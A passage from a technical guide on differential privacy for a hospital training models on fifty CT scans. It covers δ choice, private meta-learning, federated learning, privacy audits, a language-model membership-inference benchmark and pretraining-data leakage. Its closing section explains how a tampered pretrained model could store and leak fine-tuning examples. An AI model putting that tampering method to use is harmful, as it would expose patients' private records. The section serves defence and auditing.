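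For fifty scans, the usual choice of δ = 1/n gives 0.02, which is too weak. Other common rules also give values well above 0.00001. Mokhtari and colleagues recommend the largest power of ten that is no more than 1/n, which is sensible for their large datasets but gives 0.01 here. The 1/n² rule used by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives 0.0004. A weak δ can also make ε misleadingly low. With full-batch training, the noise that gives ε = 1 at δ = 0.02 gives ε of about 2.5 at δ = 0.00001. Lowering δ from 0.02 to 0.00001 while keeping ε at 1 requires about 2.3 times as much noise, which the hospital should accept.

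For a patient with several scans, a guarantee for single scans weakens in δ as well as in ε. Li, Khodak and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Meta-Learning*, give the standard conversion for k records:

(ε, δ) becomes (kε, k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ).

For a patient with eight scans, a per-scan guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 weakens to ε = 8 and δ = 0.088. The hospital can give each patient the original guarantee with the same noise if it samples patients instead of scans, averages the gradients of each sampled patient's scans, and clips that average to length C.

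### Learning from other institutions

With so few patients of its own, the hospital might start from a model that other hospitals helped to train. Li and colleagues designed a private form of meta-learning that could do this. A central server sends a starting model to each hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own data with DP-SGD and returns the result, and the server moves the starting model towards the results it receives. Because each hospital adds noise before it sends anything, its patients are protected from the server as well as from later users.

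The experiments used new tasks with five classes and five examples per class, drawn from handwritten characters (Omniglot) and small photographs (Mini-ImageNet). Models trained without meta-learning were about 62% accurate on Omniglot and 36% on Mini-ImageNet. Private meta-learning was more accurate than this but less accurate than the non-private version, though the gap narrowed as the practice tasks got more examples. A stricter version, which hides each participant's whole dataset from the server, never beat training without meta-learning.

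The privacy guarantee assumes that no two practice tasks share a record. The experiments used up to a million tasks, and Mini-ImageNet has only 60,000 images, so the tasks must have reused images many times. A developer who draws overlapping tasks from one collection of patients would have to add up each patient's privacy loss over all the tasks that include that patient.

Private meta-learning also doesn't protect the hospital's fifty patients. In Li and colleagues' design, a new participant, here the hospital, adapts the starting model without noise because the adapted model stays on its own computers. If the hospital published the adapted model, it would need to protect its patients' data separately.

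Federated learning trains one shared model by combining updates from many participants. Tobaben and colleagues tested it on FLAIR, a collection of photographs from about 50,000 people, with a privacy guarantee of ε = 2 covering everything each person contributed. Using FiLM with a small backbone, they raised the average precision across labels from 44.3% in earlier work to 51.9%, though a figure caption lists the earlier score as 47.2%. Each participant sent about 17,000 numbers per round instead of more than 11 million. A larger backbone raised the score to 59%, compared with 74.7% for the best model trained without differential privacy.

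In FLAIR, 41,131 people took part in training, with about eight photographs each. Because there were so many people, the noise needed to hide any one of them was small relative to their combined contribution. If a group of ten hospitals tried to hide each hospital's whole contribution, the noise would have to cover a tenth of the data. The group should protect individual patients instead, and the model's accuracy would then depend on the total number of patients. With ten patients per disease at each hospital, the group would have 100 shots per disease, enough for useful private training on easy images but not on hard ones.

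### A decision for fifty scans

The hospital has five ways to use its scans:

| Option | Likely accuracy | Protection for the fifty patients |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a model trained without privacy | Highest of the published options that use the scans | Will probably fail the membership test |
| Publish a private model at ε = 8 | Well below ordinary training | TPR capped at 7.7% when the FPR is 0.1% |
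| Publish a private model at ε = 1 | Probably close to guessing | TPR capped at 0.24%, within the hospital's limit |
| Publish a model trained only on public data | Unknown until tested | Their scans are not in the model |
| Train without privacy and keep the model in the hospital | The same as the first option | Depends on access controls |

Only the third and fourth options are certain to meet the hospital's limit, and the third is unlikely to produce a useful model. At ten shots and ε = 1, models were about 20% accurate on CIFAR-10, even though its images are much easier to transfer to than CT scans and the δ was weaker than the hospital should use.

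Using a public model without training it on the hospital's scans gives ε = 0, but it may not work either. In Mokhtari and colleagues' tests, a large general-purpose public model had an AUC of 0.59 on chest X-rays and 0.51 on retinal images, where guessing gives 0.5. A newer model, or one trained on public lung scans of related diseases, might do better. The hospital can use its fifty scans to test a model. At 70% accuracy, the standard error would be about 6.5 percentage points, small enough to tell a promising model from a useless one.

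Before ruling out private training, the hospital should test it on public scans. It can take five diagnoses from a public CT collection, keep ten patients with each, and train one head at ε = 1 and another at ε = 8, both with δ = 0.00001. It should repeat this with many random selections of patients and compare the results with those of the public model alone. If private training doesn't clearly improve on the public model, the hospital has no reason to expose its fifty patients to even a small risk.

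On current evidence, the hospital should publish a model trained only on public data, if one performs well enough, and keep any model trained on the fifty scans for its own doctors. It can reconsider when it has data from a few hundred patients with each disease.

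## Auditing the guarantee and the pretrained model

A hospital that trains with differential privacy usually relies on software somebody else wrote. If a mistake in that software makes the noise too small, the stated ε is wrong, and the only visible sign may be that the model is more accurate than expected. To test the software, an auditor attacks models trained with it and calculates the smallest ε that could explain the attack's success. The pretrained model needs a separate check, because a guarantee for the hospital's fifty patients doesn't cover anyone in the pretraining data.

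### From an attack to a lower bound on ε

Differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ for every attack. Solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Suppose an attack has a TPR of 25% at an FPR of 1%, and δ is 0.00001. Then ε must be at least ln(0.24999/0.01), or about 3.2, so a supplier who claims ε = 1 is wrong.

That calculation treats the two rates as exact, but an auditor can only estimate them. The auditor chooses a canary, such as a scan with a wrong label, and trains the private model many times on the same dataset, adding the canary in half of the runs. Say the attack flags 125 of the 500 models trained with the canary and 5 of the 500 trained without it. The usual Clopper–Pearson method finds the most extreme rates still compatible with such counts. Here the true FPR could be as high as 2.3% and the true TPR as low as 21%, so with 95% confidence the auditor can claim only

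ε ≥ ln(0.21/0.023) ≈ 2.2.

The number of models also limits what an audit can prove. Even if the attack made no mistakes on the 1,000 models, this formula would give a lower bound of only 4.9.

An auditor who knows the shape of the noise can get a tighter bound on ε from the same models. For full-batch DP-SGD, the earlier limit on the TPR rearranges to √T/σ ≥ Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR). With a TPR of 21% and an FPR of 2.3%, the right-hand side is about 1.19, which corresponds to an ε of about 5.4. If the supplier had claimed ε = 4, this formula would have revealed a problem that the first formula missed. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) prefer this second method in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* because it gives tighter bounds.

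The hospital can't simply reuse the models from its membership test for the audit. Each was trained on exactly ten patients per disease, so leaving one patient out brings another in. The guarantee covers adding or removing one patient, and a swap does both, so a model with ε = 1 may show an ε of up to 2 in that test. For the audit, the hospital should keep the other patients fixed and only add or remove the canary. This also strengthens the attack, because the choice of other patients no longer adds noise to the scores. If the hospital trains only a head on saved features, 1,000 private training runs take little computing.

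### When the bound exceeds the claimed ε

A lower bound above the claimed ε means the supplier or the auditor made a mistake, or the auditor was unlucky. The supplier may have added too little noise, sampled the data differently than the privacy calculation assumes, or failed to limit one example's influence. The auditor may have tested the wrong privacy unit, for instance by removing all eight of a patient's scans when the guarantee covers only one. At 95% confidence, up to one in twenty audits of correct software will give a bound that is too high.

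Dorseuil and colleagues found that the auditors in many published audits raise this error rate without disclosing it. The auditors try many score thresholds on the same results and report the one that gives the highest bound, so the reported bound is partly due to chance. In Dorseuil and colleagues' re-analysis of earlier audits, uncorrected bounds exceeded the theoretical ε up to four times as often as the stated confidence allowed. Valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% lower.

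The simplest remedy is to fix the threshold or the FPR before seeing any scores, as the hospital's specification does. An auditor can also choose the threshold using half of the models and calculate the bound from the other half, or divide the permitted error among all the thresholds. With twenty thresholds chosen in advance, dividing the error lowers the bound in the example from 2.2 to 1.8.

A lower bound below the claimed ε doesn't confirm the claim. If the supplier claims ε = 1 and the audit gives ε ≥ 0.3, the true value could still be 5, because a better attack might have given a higher bound.

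### Audits that use one training run

Training a large model 1,000 times is rarely affordable. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced the many runs with many canaries in a single run. The auditor:

1. prepares a set of canaries and flips a coin for each one to decide whether to include it;
2. trains one model on the ordinary data and the included canaries;
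3. scores every canary, for example by the model's loss on it;
4. guesses "included" for the highest scores and "left out" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest;
5. counts the correct guesses.

If δ is zero, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), whatever the attack. For ε = 1, that is 73%. If 75 of 100 guesses are right, the best estimate of ε is ln 3, or 1.1, but the lower bound at 95% confidence is only about 0.7. With 750 right out of 1,000, the lower bound rises to 0.98. Skipping the uncertain canaries helps because a few very accurate guesses give a higher lower bound than many mediocre ones.

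On CIFAR-10, Steinke and colleagues showed that ε was at least 1.8 for a model with a theoretical ε of 4. Their auditor saw the weights after every training step, which is more than anyone could see from a published model file. The 1.8 may be slightly too high, since Dorseuil and colleagues list this study among those that chose the best number of guesses after seeing the results.

Later work shows that the gap is hard to close. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that audits can approach the true ε with enough runs and the right pair of datasets, but that one-run audits of some algorithms apparently can't. For an auditor who sees only the final model, *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) raised the bound up to threefold in some cases with a stronger attack. For an auditor who sees every step,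 *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) got tighter bounds by keeping the numerical scores instead of reducing them to guesses.

Even so, *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports average bounds of only about 0.7 and 1.0 for models trained at ε = 10, with a spread of about 0.4 between runs. At ε = 1, the bounds were close to zero. For fine-tuned language models, *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* reports a bound of about 1 for a theoretical ε of 4, using specially designed canaries without shadow models or access to intermediate steps.

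A one-run audit can therefore catch a serious mistake in the software but will probably miss a moderate one. It also suits large datasets better than the hospital's. If the hospital flipped a coin for each of its hundred test patients and trained one model on those selected, it would need to guess at least 81 of the coin flips correctly to reject a claim of ε = 1, so it should use many runs instead.

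### Theory and attack at ten shots

Tobaben and colleagues ran LiRA against private few-shot models as well as ordinary ones. One of their settings was CIFAR-100 with ten shots, a FiLM adapter, ε = 2 and δ = 0.001. At an FPR of 1%, that guarantee allows a TPR of at most

e² × 0.01 + 0.001 ≈ 7.5%.

Tobaben and colleagues measured a true positive rate of 2.5%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the cap is 0.84% and they measured 0.3%, compared with 52.5% for the same kind of model without differential privacy. The 2.5% implies a lower bound on ε of about 0.9, less than half the stated value, even before allowing for sampling error.

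Some of the gap exists because the theoretical cap is loose. The 7.5% figure comes from the general inequality, which covers every kind of private training. If every training step used all the images, the formula for full-batch DP-SGD would lower the cap to about 5.1%. The privacy accountant in these experiments also tends to overestimate ε slightly, so the true cap is probably even lower.

LiRA was also limited as an attack because it used only the model's outputs, knew none of the other training images for certain, and averaged its results over ordinary pictures. The guarantee has to hold for the most exposed record, even against an attacker who knows everything else. The theoretical bound is nearly exact in such extreme conditions. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes an earlier audit that came close to the theoretical ε by training on a single example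 or none. Aerni and colleagues' canary tests showed that averages over ordinary pictures can also hide substantial leakage from the most exposed records.

Private models also learned little from ten shots, which may be a less flattering reason that they leaked little.

Most patients in a dataset like this probably face a risk well below 7.5%, but the experiment can't rule out that a few face more than 2.5%. The hospital should base its decision on the cap, because reducing the noise in response to LiRA's 2.5% result would weaken protection for the patients whose higher risk is least likely to show up in an average.

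### A benchmark of private language models

The benchmark by Marek and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested whether equal guarantees give equal protection in practice. It covers nine pretrained language models from the Pythia, GPT-Neo and OLMo families, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, all small by current standards. The table shows the AUC of RMIA with one shadow model against Pythia 1B. As before, text is "familiar" if it resembles the pretraining data and "unfamiliar" otherwise.

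| Method | Familiar, no privacy | Familiar, ε = 8 | Familiar, ε = 0.1 | Unfamiliar, no privacy | Unfamiliar, ε = 8 | Unfamiliar, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Head only | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Average | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

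Marek and colleagues conclude that private fine-tuning leaks more when the new data resemble the pretraining data. Exact overlap made almost no difference. At ε = 8, the average AUC was 0.76 for books that Pythia had already trained on and 0.77 for similar books it hadn't.

The evidence for the main conclusion is mixed. At ε = 8, familiar text leaked more on average in six of the seven models pretrained on the Pile text collection. At ε = 0.1, that was true only of Pythia 1B, and unfamiliar text leaked more in five of the other six models. The two groups of text also differ in more than familiarity, since one contains books, computer code and emails and the other contains dialogues and German. A cleaner test would fine-tune models on the same texts and compare those that were pretrained on similar text with those that were not.

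### AUCs above the theoretical limit

The results at ε = 0.1 can't all be right. When δ is negligible, a guarantee of ε caps the expected AUC at e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.525 here. The average AUCs are 0.64 and 0.61, and full fine-tuning on computer code reached 0.80. If the experiment replaced texts instead of adding or removing them, ε would double, but the cap would rise only to 0.55. Taken as an audit, these AUCs would mean that the training software had failed to provide the guaranteed privacy.

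Other results in the benchmark point to the attack instead. When Marek and colleagues replaced the shadow model with the public base model, the average AUC at ε = 0.1 fell to 0.51 for both kinds of text. An attack that used no comparison model also scored about 0.51. If the members and non-members had been noticeably different kinds of text, those attacks would probably have detected it. Marek and colleagues also reported the best AUC from a range of attack settings, which inflates results, but they seem to have done the same for the attack using the base model, which still scored only 0.51.

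The shadow model is the most likely cause. It was trained on "a different split of the same fine-tuning data". If that split contained the texts that served as non-members for the target, the shadow model would have memorised some of them. Because the attack compares the two models' losses, it could then separate members from non-members even if the target had learned nothing. This could explain an AUC of 0.64 only if the shadow model had a weaker privacy guarantee than the target, or none. With ε = 0.1 for each model, the cap would again be 0.55.

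The tester could settle the matter by attacking the base model with the same shadow model and texts. The base model has had no fine-tuning, so for text outside its pretraining data, any AUC clearly above 0.5 must come from the shadow model or from differences between the member and non-member texts. The hospital should run this control whenever it uses a shadow model, and should train that model on data from patients who are not in the test.

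One canary result is also puzzling, and it does not involve a shadow model. A guarantee of ε = 0.1 caps the average exposure at about 1.6. But with full fine-tuning on familiar text, random canaries had an average exposure of 3.7 at ε = 0.1 and only 1.6 at ε = 8, even though the smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The planted canaries in each dataset all use tokens from the same set of ten. If the training noise happened to make those tokens more probable, all the planted canaries would move up the ranking together, and this chance effect would look like consistent memorisation.

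Until someone resolves these conflicts, the shadow-model AUCs at ε = 8 are also doubtful, although they don't exceed their cap. The attacks that use the base model provide safer evidence. At ε = 8, their average AUC was 0.55 on familiar text and 0.51 on unfamiliar text, which modestly supports the idea that familiar text leaks more.

Marek and colleagues recommend values of ε below 0.1, but in their own tests at ε = 0.1, Pythia 1B predicted new text worse after fine-tuning than before it, with every method and on all six text collections. Even at ε = 8, it clearly improved only on the chat dialogues. A hospital that needs ε below 0.1 would therefore do better to use the base model unchanged.

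### What private fine-tuning leaves unprotected

In a 2024 position paper, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini challenged the assumption, usual in studies of private fine-tuning, that pretraining data are harmless because they are public. The people described on a public web page may never have agreed to its publication, let alone to a model that can repeat it years later. Somebody may have posted it by mistake or for a small audience. Calling a fine-tuned model "differentially private" can therefore mislead people whose data were only in the pretraining set. *Auditing Empirical Privacy Protection of Private LLM Adaptations* takes up this concern by testing the risks to both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data.

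The Pile, for example, includes the Enron emails, internal messages that US regulators published while investigating the energy company. The employees who wrote them didn't choose to make them public. Marek and colleagues found 18 passages from the emails that Pythia 1B could reproduce exactly.

Fine-tuning doesn't remove memorised passages from a model. Marek and colleagues took 505 passages that a larger Pythia model had memorised and tested fine-tuned versions of Pythia 1B on them. Most versions still reproduced more than 460. Prefix tuning lowered the number to about 430 at ε = 0.1, but it also made the model worse at predicting text in general. It doesn't protect the passages, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the prefix.

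For the hospital, the problem is most serious when the same patient is in both datasets. Suppose a network of hospitals has pretrained a backbone on its own scans, including some from the hospital's fifty patients. Fine-tuning with ε = 1 limits only the privacy loss that fine-tuning adds. If the network trained the backbone without differential privacy, those patients have no overall guarantee. If it used ε = 3, the total for a patient in both datasets is ε = 4.

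Marek and colleagues propose a joint audit for this case, which compares a record that was in both stages with one that was in neither. The hospital can't run that audit alone because it would have to repeat the pretraining. It should ask the developer which patients the backbone was trained on and what guarantee, if any, covers them.

### Tampered pretrained models

A pretrained model that somebody has tampered with can also endanger the fine-tuning data. Tian and colleagues' tampered backbones, described earlier, revealed whether a particular person was in that data. In principle, a tampered model could capture the fine-tuning examples themselves.

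The reason lies in how training changes a model. Suppose a unit inside the network computes w·x + b from an input x. One training step on that input changes the weights and the offset by

Δw = −ηg·x and Δb = −ηg,

where η is the step size and g measures how the loss depends on the unit's output. Dividing Δw by Δb gives x exactly. Normally many examples change the same unit over many steps, and their traces blur together. An attacker who prepares the model could include units that respond to very few inputs and then stop changing. Each might keep a nearly clean copy of one example, which the attacker could recover by comparing the published weights with the original ones.

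Full fine-tuning gives such an attack the most parameters to use, because it updates every layer. Training only a head leaves far fewer parameters that could store a copy of training data, though the attacker would still control the features the head receives.

DP-SGD also protects against this attack, as long as the hospital uses its own trusted training code. Clipping and noise limit each patient's influence whatever the starting weights, even if they are malicious. But a tampered model can bring an attack closer to the theoretical cap. Dorseuil and colleagues mention audits that start from adversarial weights to get tighter bounds. If the pretrained model comes from an unknown source, the hospital therefore can't assume that attacks will stay near LiRA's 2.5% rather than approach the 7.5% that the guarantee allows.

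The hospital should download the backbone from its original publisher and compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the published one. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since the publisher computed the hash, but it doesn't show that the publisher is honest. Any audit should start from the exact file the hospital will use, because auditing a clean copy could miss leaks from a tampered one.
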